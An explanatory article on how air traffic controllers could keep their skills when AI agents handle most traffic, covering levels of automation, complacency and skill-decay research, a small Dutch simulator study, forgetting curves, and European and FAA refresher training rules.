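# Keeping air traffic controllers competent when AI handles most of the traffic: recurrent, on-the-job and failure training

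## Air traffic control, its automation and the practice it removes

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart. Controllers are licensed people on the ground who follow flights on a radar display and tell pilots by radio to climb, descend, turn or slow down. Tower controllers look after runways and taxiways, approach controllers handle arrivals and departures around an airport, and area controllers (called en route controllers in the United States) handle the traffic in between, most of it at high altitude.

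Researchers are building AI agents, software that itself chooses which instructions to give aircraft. If agents came to handle most of the traffic, controllers would lose the daily work that keeps them skilled, yet they might still have to take over when the software fails. How to keep them competent is an open problem. No control unit runs this way yet, so the evidence comes from controllers working today, simulator experiments, and other professions that already work with a lot of automation, such as airline pilots.

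### The work at one sector

One controller or a small team handles each block of airspace, called a sector. When two people share a sector, the executive controller watches the radar and talks to the pilots, while the planning controller reviews upcoming flights and arranges with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave.

A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft separated by a minimum distance, which varies with the type of sector. In the training airspace of NATS, the company that runs en route control in the United Kingdom, any two aircraft must be either five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

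Carvell and colleagues illustrate the task with two flights, BAW123 and AEU666. To add numbers, suppose AEU666 is cruising at 35,000 feet and BAW123, at 30,000 feet, asks to climb to 37,000. Their tracks cross at right angles. Each aircraft is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and covers eight miles a minute, so both will reach it in five minutes. If BAW123 climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will reach 35,000 feet at the crossing point just as AEU666 arrives. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will pass 36,000 feet after three minutes, while the two aircraft are still more than 20 miles apart, so there is no conflict.

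The controller finds the conflict before anything on the radar display looks wrong, by repeatedly scanning the traffic and estimating where each pair of flights that might meet will be some minutes later. Those positions depend on each aircraft's type and weight, the wind, and how promptly the pilot acts. The controller judges this by feel rather than working it out on paper, having watched many similar aircraft climb.

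The controller can then clear BAW123 to 34,000 feet only, which keeps it 1,000 feet below the other flight, and give it the rest of the climb once the tracks have crossed, or turn AEU666 slightly so that it passes behind and let BAW123 climb without a stop. NATS teaches its trainees to give instructions that stay safe even if no further instruction follows. The stop at 34,000 feet meets that standard, but a clearance straight to 37,000 feet in the hope of a quick climb does not, even if it usually works.

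The controller speaks the instruction, listens for mistakes as the pilot repeats it, and checks on the radar that the aircraft complies. While other flights call in, the controller has to remember that BAW123 is at 34,000 feet and still needs the rest of its climb. Before it enters the next sector, the controllers of the two sectors agree on the heading and level at which it will cross the boundary, which they call a coordination. Handing over an aircraft in any other state counts as bad controlling, according to *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), a study based on observation in two British operations rooms and discussions with 12 controllers.

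Controllers are better at some parts of this work than others. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report from a US scientific advisory body, lists weaknesses they share with other skilled operators: they can miss rare events, see what they expect to see, misjudge paths through space and time, and forget things while working on something else. They solve problems very well when the information they need is clear and stays in view.

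Learning the job takes years, and much of what a controller learns is local. NATS trainees start with a five-month Basic course of classroom teaching and about 30 simulator exercises. The exercises are set in an invented sector called Medway, and a "pseudo-pilot" plays the crews. Trainees later move to a control centre, where they handle real traffic under an instructor. Finally, they must validate, which means qualifying to work a particular sector alone. Sectors differ in their traffic, and controllers may work only those on which they have validated. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports that controllers in the United Kingdom must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep a validation.

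### What the software does today

Area controllers already need a good deal of software to manage present traffic. Their tools predict each aircraft's path from the instructions it has received and warn when two predicted paths come too close. The warnings are often wrong. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half the potential conflicts one tool displayed were never conflicts, and that the job was to get "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts".

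The National Research Council gives a statistical reason for this. Its example is a warning system that catches 999 of every 1,000 real hazards and gives a false alarm in 5.9 per cent of harmless cases. If only one case in 1,000 is a real hazard, about one alarm in 59 is genuine. Telling genuine alarms from false ones is a skill that controllers learn by using the tool on live traffic and swapping tips with colleagues on their shifts.

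In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues, several of them NATS staff, wrote that no system anywhere automates the controller's decision-making, despite more than five decades of research. They said that existing tools predict paths and flag conflicts, but the controller decides how to resolve them. They considered ARGOS the closest to an exception. It is a prototype at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes the centre's existing aids as limited to detecting conflicts and presents ARGOS as the next-generation system that will go further. At the start of 2026 ARGOS was not in operation, and it used rules of thumb rather than recent machine-learning methods.

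Work in simulation is further along. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, runs AI agents in a digital replica of British airspace, and college instructors grade them on exercises adapted from the Basic course. In August 2025, the better of two agents still fell short of the required standard for safety. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried a "digital controller" that takes over selected tasks by agreement with the human controller. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that such pairs handled up to 25 per cent more traffic in simulation than the present maximum for a sector. If a centre used that extra capacity and the software failed, one person would have to take over more aircraft than today's rules allow.

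The system that has drawn the most political attention does much less than its publicity might suggest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, around Washington on 21 September 2026, and extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. SMART draws on about 200 data streams, predicts where congestion will build up, and proposes routes and schedules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, traces what happens to a proposal. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, the command centre passes them to individual facilities, and local managers there decide whether to act. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the software a planning layer and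 leaves separation with controllers. "This is not about automating air traffic control," the head of the company that makes it says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers a House hearing on 1 December 2026, at which the FAA's administrator said that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and kept it separate from the systems controllers use. Twenty-four House Democrats had complained that the nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. When asked for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready, the administrator named none. The committee's senior Democrat said that aviation unions were contradicting the FAA's assurance that controllers' procedures had not changed. The unions' claim is worth following, but as publicly described, SMART affects which flights reach a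 sector and when. Controllers still have to manage the climb of BAW123 themselves, so the tool removes little or none of the practice that matters here.

Three days after the expansion, communications trouble at the en route centres led the FAA to ground flights nationwide for about four hours. Some people suspected SMART, but its maker denied any connection and the FAA described the trouble as a temporary telecommunications outage, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). On these accounts it was not an AI failure, but it shows the limits of the standard fallback. Holding departures on the ground keeps new traffic out of the sky, but someone still has to separate the aircraft already flying.

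### Who chooses the instruction

Procter and Rouncefield, in their 2026 paper, sketch two ways in which a controller and an agent might share a sector. In one, the agent controls the traffic while the controller supervises and steps in if an action it proposes seems wrong. In the other, the controller runs the sector and the agent recommends actions, which the controller accepts or rejects. Applied to BAW123 and AEU666, the division of work would look roughly like this:

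| Step | Agent recommends, controller decides | Agent controls, controller supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the flights may conflict | Agent, often before the controller | Agent; the controller only by looking for it |
| Judge how fast BAW123 will climb | Controller, when checking the advice | Controller, when checking the agent's plan |
| Think of a remedy | Agent; the controller after rejecting its advice | Agent; the controller after stepping in |
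| Commit to the remedy | Controller | Agent, unless the controller objects |
| Give the instruction and check compliance | Controller | Agent, with the controller watching |
| Remember to finish the climb | Controller, perhaps with a prompt | Agent |

The National Research Council's ten-level scale of automation helps to place these. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. An agent that recommends sits at level 4, where it suggests one course of action, or at level 5, where it also carries out the suggestion if the human approves. Supervision could mean level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto, or level 7, where the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. Procter and Rouncefield's wording suggests level 6. If the time for a veto is short, this is demanding, because the controller has to work out the climb of BAW123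 before that time runs out. At level 7 the controller can only correct the effects of an action the computer has already taken.

Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes a similar choice for developers. They can build tools that speed up human decisions, or highly automated systems whose decisions operators monitor. Hendrickx associates the second approach with too little attention to what operators need.

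The recommending agent may weaken controllers' skill even though they still make the decisions. In 1998, when a tool that would advise controllers on resolving conflicts was in field trials, the National Research Council warned that controllers who found such advice good and came to rely on it might get worse at resolving conflicts themselves. Recognising that "stop BAW123 at 34,000 feet" is a sound idea is easier than coming up with it. A controller who forms a plan before looking at the recommendation gets nearly all the practice of today's job, while one who reads the recommendation and clicks gets very little, though both have the same formal authority.

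### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with industrial process control as her main example. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the system fails. But people become skilled at running a process by running it, and they need frequent practice to time their actions well and recall quickly what to do. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic system may therefore be a novice again. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

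She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who rely on skills they acquired before the change. Their successors will not have those skills. A new system can therefore look safe for years because of training that it has made impossible to repeat. A trial with today's air traffic controllers is thus weak evidence of how people who qualified alongside an agent would cope.

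The argument is based on general facts about memory and skill and does not include a rate of loss. The National Research Council broadly accepted it for controllers, writing that there was little doubt that automating a function eventually degrades the manual skill, but that the size of the decline in air traffic control was not well known. Procter and Rouncefield repeat the warning for controllers who move into a purely supervisory role.

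A former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg surveyed working controllers for a doctorate and summarises the results in allAfrica's *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?* The findings included complacency, overreliance and diminishing manual skills, along with a heavier workload whenever the automation failed. A survey like this cannot measure how much worse controllers would perform without the tools, but it does suggest that controllers share the theorists' concern, and that the concern arises well before software makes the decisions.

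Supervision can also be practice, which is one objection to Bainbridge. A supervisor who really checks each of the agent's plans has to scan and predict much as before, but nothing in the arrangement makes the supervisor do so. A controller at a conventional sector who fails to predict soon sees the effect in the traffic, while a supervisor who stops predicting sees no difference on the screen until the agent makes a mistake.

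### Lost picture, misplaced trust, lost skill

People often describe controllers as "out of the loop", but the phrase covers three problems that need different remedies. Suppose an agent has been running the sector for an hour, and BAW123 and AEU666 are four minutes from the crossing point.

When the agent stops working, a controller can be as capable as ever and still not know that BAW123 is climbing, or to what level the agent cleared it. The controller lacks a current picture of the traffic, which researchers call situation awareness. The National Research Council found fairly compelling evidence, from laboratory work, simulations and aircraft accidents, that people are less aware of changes someone or something else makes than of changes they make themselves. It also cited 1997 research by Isaac that linked the automatic updating of flight strips, the slips that record each flight's details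 and instructions, to a loss of awareness when the radar failed. Better displays help, though the council thought they would not be enough on their own. Giving controllers time to take in the traffic before they assume control would also help.

Now suppose the agent keeps working but mistakenly clears BAW123 straight to 37,000 feet. The controller sees the clearance, briefly doubts it, and lets it pass because the agent has been right for months. This kind of deference is usually called complacency. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, which the National Research Council also describes, people detected failures less well when the automation was highly and consistently reliable than when they did the same task by hand. The effect was greatest when they had several tasks at once. Bainbridge had already noted the irony that the more reliable a system is, the rarer its failures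 are and the more likely its monitor is to miss one. Most of the supporting incidents come from flight decks. Controllers might need to experience failures and learn where a particular agent tends to go wrong.

In a third version, the controller knows where every aircraft is and rightly distrusts the agent, but still takes a minute to see that the climb will end in a conflict, or turns AEU666 into the path of another flight. This is skill decay, the loss of an ability after a period without using it. The controller needs practice, because neither a display nor healthy suspicion of the agent will restore the skill.

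Training against skill decay is aimed mainly at this last problem. It probably helps a little with the traffic picture, since a practised controller should make sense of a crowded screen faster. But a controller can't learn an aircraft's current position from a simulator session held last month.

In a real failure, these problems would add up. The National Research Council compared the time a controller needs to restore safe separation with the time the traffic allows. A controller with a poor picture of the traffic or rusty skills needs more time, and if automation lets a centre pack more aircraft into the sector, less time is available. The council called its curve for the time needed plausible but hypothetical, and had no measurements to base it on. Still, the comparison explains why a modest loss of skill that is harmless in today's traffic could matter a great deal in the denser traffic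 that an agent makes possible.

Losing a skill does not always reduce safety. Controllers have become less adept at entering data by hand since software took over much of that work, and the National Research Council saw no harm in it. The council also thought that a controller whose display projects aircraft's future paths might lose some ability to project them mentally but still benefit overall, because the better information makes conflicts easier to solve. That benefit disappears if the fault that stops the agent also removes the projected paths from the screen, so deciding which skills to protect requires knowing which equipment would still work after a failure.

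## Which controller skills fade, and how fast

Some skills fade within weeks of disuse while others last for years, but there are hardly any measurements of which air traffic control skills fade quickly. The most direct evidence comes from five people in a Dutch military simulator. The rest comes from laboratory tasks, pilots and other professions, or expert judgement, and needs some adapting before it applies to controllers.

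### How much people lose without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pools experiments in which researchers trained adults on a task, tested them, left them without practice for a known time (the retention interval) and tested them again. It covers 178 independent results from 8,719 people, after the removal of outliers. It expresses each loss as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. An effect size of −1 means the average person has dropped to a level that about 84 per cent of freshly trained people would beat.

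The average loss over all intervals was large, with an effect size of −0.95. For gaps of more than a year, the paper's results table gives −1.27, from only three results, while its abstract gives −1.4. An effect size of −1.4 means that roughly 92 per cent of freshly trained people would outscore the average participant after such a gap. Arthur and colleagues misread it as meaning that the average participant performed at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, but an effect size doesn't measure what fraction of a skill is left.

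The figures don't form a smooth curve either. The loss was −1.01 after one to seven days and −1.52 in the second week, but −0.65 after one to three months and −1.39 after three to six. Studies with short gaps used different tasks from studies with long gaps, which presumably explains why the loss appears to shrink after the second week. Most of the results, 88 per cent, came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, found a much smaller average loss of −0.38 and also found no clear linear link between the length of the gap and the loss.

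A larger and newer meta-analysis does show a steady decline. Tatel's doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), drew on 457 sources and estimated that people lose 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed for each month without regular use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article, gives the same monthly rates and adds that people had lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

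Those numbers are a poor basis for planning controllers' training because they describe a different kind of skill. Tatel included only tasks that end in a bodily movement, such as surgical procedures, and excluded tasks whose output is purely spoken, as controllers' instructions are. Nearly half of the retention intervals were also shorter than a week.

Tatel also points out that many experimenters average a person's scores over several attempts after the gap. People relearn quickly, so the average understates how much skill they had lost at the first attempt, which is the only attempt a controller gets when taking over from a failed agent.

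### Movement and thought

In their 1998 analysis, Arthur and colleagues found that people lost less skill on physical tasks (−0.75) than on cognitive ones (−1.15), which they defined as tasks involving perception, mental operations, problem solving and decisions. Tatel found a similar pattern when he repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only movement skills. The loss of accuracy within the first week shrank from −1.01 to −0.13. The two analyses also differ in other ways, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap.

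Air traffic control is cognitive, continuous and a real job. Only 15 of the 178 results in the 1998 collection came from tasks with all three features, and many of the experiments used mazes and tracking games. Arthur and colleagues also left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap. Some psychologists had expected thinking skills to last better than physical ones because people can rehearse them anywhere. A controller who watches an agent and works out a plan for each conflict would be doing something close to mental rehearsal, and might lose less skill than the −1.15 indicates.

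Airline pilots are a closer comparison, since software has done much of their work for decades. In one experiment, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, flew a simulator while researchers varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off. Yet the group's hand-flying was only a little rusty overall. When they flew an arrival with both switched off, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. Their speed control was worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, where pilots flying by hand missed up to 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

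The 16 pilots had much more trouble when they lost the computer that normally follows the route and had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the flight. Seven misjudged when to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three went below the minimum height. Only one pilot made no error of this sort. In another test, the researchers gave the pilot's altimeter a fault. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height.

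About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which would account for about 30 per cent of the variation between pilots. Mentally following the automation may help pilots keep the skill, which would support the idea that supervision can be practice. But weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, and with 16 people it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

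The experiment is also limited in a more basic way, because nobody gave these pilots the same tests before they moved to automated aircraft. It therefore cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. The difference between their flying and navigating may also partly reflect how hard the two sets of tasks were. Still, the results agree with the laboratory work, which is worrying for controllers because their job involves few movements beyond speaking and operating a screen.

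### Five controllers after a break

*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes a study in the Netherlands in which five military approach controllers did a busy simulator exercise twice, with a planned gap of two to four months. The instrument landing system, which guides pilots to the runway by radio, failed at the end of each run. The controller then had to talk an aircraft down using radar, a procedure controllers seldom need. An instructor marked the work out of 10, with 6 as the standard. Anyone who scored below 6 the first time had to train back up to that standard before the gap began.

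The experiment was an early trial of a retention model from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The model predicts how performance changes during periods with and without practice, with different curves for students, novices, intermediates and experts. It groups the influences on decay into training quality, task type, personal factors and conditions. It is based on a 2020 literature review by Vlasblom and colleagues, *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*. Novices are generally expected to lose skill soon after they stop practising, and experts to keep it for longer.

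The average mark was 7.0 both times, but this doesn't show that a few months away do no harm, because two of the five were licensed controllers who kept working their normal shifts. A third was a student who had last practised two months before the second session. The other two were instructors who no longer worked operational shifts, and they produced the only two sessions below standard.

The older instructor, the only expert in the group, had not handled busy traffic for 18 months before the first session and scored 5. After five practice sessions and then a gap of three and a half months, the same instructor scored 7. This looks like decay followed by quick recovery. The younger instructor, whom the researchers classed as a novice, scored 7 after 18 months away and 5 after three and a half months, despite three practice sessions in between. Decay doesn't easily explain a better score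 after the longer gap. This instructor had also slept less than usual before the second session.

Ten Hove and colleagues expect no decay over at least four months in controllers with intermediate or expert experience, but their data cannot support that. The intermediate controllers had kept working, and the "expert" result comes from one person who had just had extra training. The researchers call the study preliminary, ran no significance tests and warn against generalising from it. They could not recruit experienced operational controllers, whose skills an AI agent would put at risk first.

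Eye-tracking might have caught changes an instructor would miss. The software counted an aircraft as seen if the controller looked at its label for at least 150 milliseconds, and calculated the share of aircraft seen in each 15-second window. For the younger instructor, that share fell from 43 to 35 per cent, and the gaze covered less of the screen in the weak session. For the older instructor, it rose from 37 to 42 per cent as performance improved. Participants also said they stopped their regular scan and concentrated on the flights in conflict, missing others.

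A rusty controller might plausibly behave this way, but the recordings are too patchy to confirm it. The tracker captured 90 per cent of the younger instructor's first session and only 65 per cent of the second. It was least accurate near the corners and top of the screen, and it lost track of people's eyes when they leaned forward or back, so some of the narrowing may be due to missing data. Other figures from the same recordings show the opposite pattern. The younger instructor missed fewer aircraft in the weak session (10 of 48, against 14 of 50), and the older one took longer to notice new aircraft in the good session. For the two licensed controllers, the first-session recordings were incomplete or missing.

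### The skill in parts

The instructor also marked separate competencies, which gives a rough breakdown of the job. The figures are averages of five people's marks, so a two-point change in one person's mark moves an average by 0.4.

| What the instructor marked | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Analysing | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Planning | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Prioritising | 7.4 | 6.6 |
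| Decision making | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Coordination | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Radio telephony | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Busy traffic as a whole | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Radar talk-down | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Scanning improved on average, but it was among the worst-affected competencies in the two below-standard sessions. The pilots kept their instrument scan largely intact. Unlike a pilot, who scans instruments in fixed positions, a controller scans moving aircraft and has to judge how often to check each one from which others it might meet. A controller's scan therefore relies on prediction, and may fade as the ability to predict fades.

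Every other part of the job depends on predicting conflicts, but nobody has measured how fast that skill fades. The nearest entry in the table, "Analysing", went up slightly. We don't know how quickly a controller would lose the ability to judge whether BAW123 will climb through AEU666's level in time. The laboratory results suggest it would fade faster than a movement skill, but they don't measure this judgement.

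The results for controllers and pilots are most alike on planning. The controllers' planning, prioritising and decision making all slipped, and some reported that their planning and coordination fell behind the traffic. The pilots had trouble keeping track of what came next. Neither result is strong, but both suggest that people out of practice first lose the ability to stay ahead of events, while they can still deal with the immediate situation.

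Controllers seem to retain phraseology, the standard wording of radio messages. Their marks for radio work did not change. They shortened their calls or used the wrong callsign when they were struggling, but this was probably because they had fallen behind and run out of attention rather than because they had forgotten the wording.

The participants retained the rare procedure surprisingly well. Three of the five had not talked an aircraft down for between 10 months and two years before the first session, yet they scored 7 or 8. However, a good score may not reflect extra effort. In the weak second session, the younger instructor needed 31 radio calls to complete the procedure, against an average of 16.

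There are also no measurements of how fast controllers lose local knowledge, such as which routes cause trouble in a sector and what neighbouring sectors expect. This knowledge can also become outdated without fading. EASA's *Skills and Knowledge Degradation due to Lack of Recent Practice* (2021), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that airspace rules and navigation procedures may change while controllers are away. A returning controller may then remember the old arrangement perfectly and apply it.

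### Do procedures go first?

EASA's guidance, written when the pandemic had kept many aviation staff from their normal work, lists factors that speed up or slow skill decay. EASA considers procedural skills highly prone to decay, and more so the more steps a procedure has. Complex skills should last better if people have practised them thoroughly and if the work ties many abilities together. Longer gaps make decay more likely, and inexperienced staff have less practice to draw on. Older staff lose newly learned material faster, but not what they have practised for years. Overlearning (training beyond the point of competence) strengthens the link between a situation and the right response, though EASA thinks it can also breed complacency. Worries about work or money distract people. EASA considers the combination of faded skills and new procedures particularly dangerous.

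The guidance also describes a kind of skill loss that an accuracy test could miss. After a break, a task that used to be routine takes more effort, which leaves less attention for everything else. A controller might then handle ordinary traffic without a mistake but have no attention to spare when something unexpected happens. The 31 radio calls may be an example of this.

EASA's claim that complex skills last and Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones could both be true. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how they label skills. EASA separates "cognitive skills", such as problem solving and decision making, from "knowledge", which includes remembering the steps of a procedure. Arthur and colleagues used only two categories, physical and cognitive, and recalling steps would normally count as cognitive. If people forget steps quickly but keep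 their judgement, performance on cognitive tasks can still decline faster on average than performance on physical ones.

The findings still conflict in places. Arthur and colleagues compared tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, with continuous tasks, such as problem solving. Skill at the fixed sequences faded less (−0.71 against −1.04), the opposite of what EASA would predict and of what they had expected. They suspected that an uneven mix of studies caused this, because cognitive tasks made up 85 of the 120 results for continuous tasks but only 24 of the 58 for fixed sequences. The Dutch controllers, though there were only five, retained the rare procedure but got worse at handling busy traffic. The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment but lost track of the flight, although all had received considerable training in that kind of navigation.

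Tatel's finding that complex and real-world tasks held up better than simple and artificial ones supports EASA's claim, but those were again movement tasks. EASA says that research on the decay of complex skills is limited, especially in aviation, and that it borrowed some of its conclusions from medicine and the military. Its warning about procedures seems sensible, and checklists can help with forgotten steps. The reassuring half of its claim is harder to accept for controllers. A unit that drilled emergency procedures but assumed that the ability to run a busy sector would last without practice would be relying on the half with weaker evidence.

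### Why the shape of the curve matters

We can learn little from a single test about how fast a skill fades. If a test showed that controllers had lost 20 per cent of some skill after three months without practice, we still would not know how much they would have left after a year. These numbers are invented because nobody has such a measurement.

If people retain 80 per cent of a skill after three months, the amount they retain after a year depends on the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve, they lose the same fraction of what remains every three months, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A power curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. With the formula (1 + t)^−0.161, where t is the number of months, it leaves about 66 per cent. A straight line that falls 20 points every three months leaves 20 per cent.

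| Months without practice | Straight line | Exponential | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 60% | 64% | 73% |
| 12 | 20% | 41% | 66% |

If a unit wanted nobody to fall below 70 per cent, the longest gap would be four and a half months on the straight line, slightly more on the exponential curve and just over eight months on the power curve. A unit that used the wrong curve could therefore schedule refresher training months too early or too late. Over short gaps, though, the power curve predicts the most loss, with 11 per cent gone in the first month.

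Researchers have not settled what shape the curve of skill loss takes. Arthur and colleagues planned to fit curves to their data but gave up because the data were too uneven. Tatel chose a straight line, with loss measured in standard deviations rather than percentages. A curve fitted the accuracy results somewhat better, but it implied that people regained skill at some point during the gap, which makes no sense. NLR's model uses a steep power curve for novices and an S-shaped curve for experts. If experts do lose skill along an S-shaped curve, a test after three months might find almost no loss shortly before a sharp drop.

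All of these curves describe people who have almost completely stopped practising. A controller who supervises an agent still looks at traffic every day. Tatel found signs that even infrequent chances to perform a skill slow its decline, but it is unknown how much a shift of supervision slows it.

### Judging one's own skill

Controllers may not ask for practice when they need it, because they can misjudge how far their skills have declined. EASA warns that both new and experienced staff overestimate their ability after a break. It thinks experienced staff may be more prone to this, because a long career does not make up for a lack of recent work. It gives no figures for this. Controllers do seem to notice some change. Some of the five in the Dutch experiment said they felt rusty, and in a survey of 56 controllers at three European airports during the pandemic, 78 per cent agreed to some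 degree that their skills might have declined.

Controllers can feel rusty without knowing whether they could still run the sector at its busiest. Some of the Dutch participants coped by working more cautiously and worrying less about efficiency, which is reasonable when traffic is light enough to allow it. EASA also sees a risk in controllers underestimating their skills, because self-doubt takes up attention. It wants employers to make it easy for staff to admit that they are out of practice. That helps only if staff know they are, and those who supervise a reliable AI agent get little chance to find out.

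## Recurrent training in the simulator

Qualified controllers already return to the simulator at intervals, mainly to practise events that are rare in their daily work. This suits the present job because live traffic keeps their ordinary skills fresh. If an AI agent handled the ordinary traffic, the simulator would have to maintain many of those skills too. It is uncertain how well it could do so, because the rules and manuals come from today's control units and nearly all the experiments on refresher methods come from other kinds of work.

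### What the rules require

The European Union made recurrent training, which it calls refresher training, compulsory in 2006. Its controller licensing rules, Regulation 2015/340, require every course to cover standard practices and procedures, abnormal and emergency situations, and human factors. EUROCONTROL's *ATC Refresher Training Manual* (2015) explains how to meet the rules. An abnormal situation is one that controllers don't commonly meet and for which they have no automatic skills, including work with degraded equipment. An emergency is serious, unexpected and dangerous, and needs immediate action. Human factors training must include at least teamwork, fatigue and stress. Training in the other two subjects must include standard phraseology and clear communication, because misunderstandings occur in most air traffic incidents.

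The regulation sets no interval or length for recurrent training. Each unit sets the minimum duration and frequency in its competence scheme, which its national authority approves. In one example from EUROCONTROL's manual, controllers take a five-day course every year that covers all the subjects. In another, they take a 15-day course spread over three years, with five days on one subject each year. A controller on the second plan who practises emergencies in year two does not practise them again until year five. The manual cites no research on forgetting to support either plan.

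Controllers also need refresher training to keep their licence valid. Under EASA's *Draft Annexes to draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, which contains amendments to the 2015 rules, a controller's qualification for a sector lasts at most three years. To renew it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, completed the refresher training and had a competence assessment in the three months before the qualification expires.

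EASA's *What should be assessed and/or examined in relation to refresher training* advises units to assess practical subjects in a simulator and examine the others. An assessor watching a normal shift may never see a seasonal procedure, for instance, but a simulator can produce it on demand. A licensed assessor must conduct any assessment that counts towards renewing the qualification. During the course, another qualified person, such as a human factors specialist, may conduct the assessment.

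American rules divide the subject differently. The FAA order *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), in force since August 2024, uses "proficiency training" as the general term for recurrent, refresher, supplemental and skill training. Remedial training and recertification are separate. The controllers' union, NATCA, revised the order jointly with the FAA. According to the union's summary, *FAA Order JO2120.4S Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), "skill training" now covers three kinds of training that used to have their own names.

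The FAA has also prescribed specific topics for the whole country. *Refresher Training; Order JO 3 120.4M, Air Traffic Technical Training* (2012), a two-page notice, added yearly refresher training on abandoned landings to an earlier edition of the order. The European rules name broad subjects and let each unit choose the topics. If controllers began to lose the ability to resolve ordinary conflicts, the FAA could require practice nationwide with a similar notice. In Europe, each unit would have to spot the problem in its own staff or wait for the rules to change.

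### One training cycle

EUROCONTROL's manual describes simulator training from choosing scenarios to debriefing. Units use it mostly for unusual events, but it would also work for an ordinary conflict, such as BAW123 climbing through the level of AEU666.

Training staff start by choosing what to train. They collect incident reports, observations of normal shifts, safety assessments and comments from controllers, and then score each possible scenario on three scales:

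| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1: at most once in a career | 5: typically every shift |
| Severity of the most likely outcome, if the controller has had no training for it | 1: negligible | 5: catastrophic |
| Benefit of training | 1: unimportant | 4: a safe outcome is unlikely without it |

A scenario belongs in the course if its scores add up to 7 or more, unless the benefit of training is unimportant. In the manual's example, severe weather that blocks part of the airspace scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Events whose severity the controller cannot influence get a 6 for severity, so they meet the threshold if training offers any benefit.

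Next, staff write a script for the pseudo-pilots and the people playing neighbouring sectors. It specifies when a pilot declares an emergency, the exact words of a planned misunderstanding, or when equipment fails. It should also include everyday distractions, such as a supervisor asking when a system can go offline. For the conflict with AEU666, the pseudo-pilot flying BAW123 might climb more slowly than its type usually does, while a neighbouring sector rings about another flight.

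The simulator should resemble the controller's own workstation, or the unit will spend part of the course teaching people to use it, but it may not need to be an exact copy. The National Research Council found in 1998 that researchers had not settled how much realism training needs, but it cited advice that for mainly mental tasks, accurate procedures matter more than an accurate physical layout.

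Many courses begin with theory and a briefing, so the controller already knows what will go wrong in the exercise and gets no practice in noticing it. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends running the first exercise without a briefing. The instructor asks the controller to treat it as a routine shift, and the only unusual thing in the script may be traffic at 120 per cent of the normal level. The controller is still only partly surprised, because people on a course expect something to happen.

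During this first run, the instructor steps in only if the controller has no plan. Afterwards the two of them go through the exercise together, and the controller does most of the talking. They are usually colleagues with similar skills, so the instructor points out what happened and asks about it without passing judgement. The controller then studies any theory that would help and does two more exercises similar to the first, in which the instructor intervenes more freely. The cycle ends with a debriefing on what has improved and what needs more practice.

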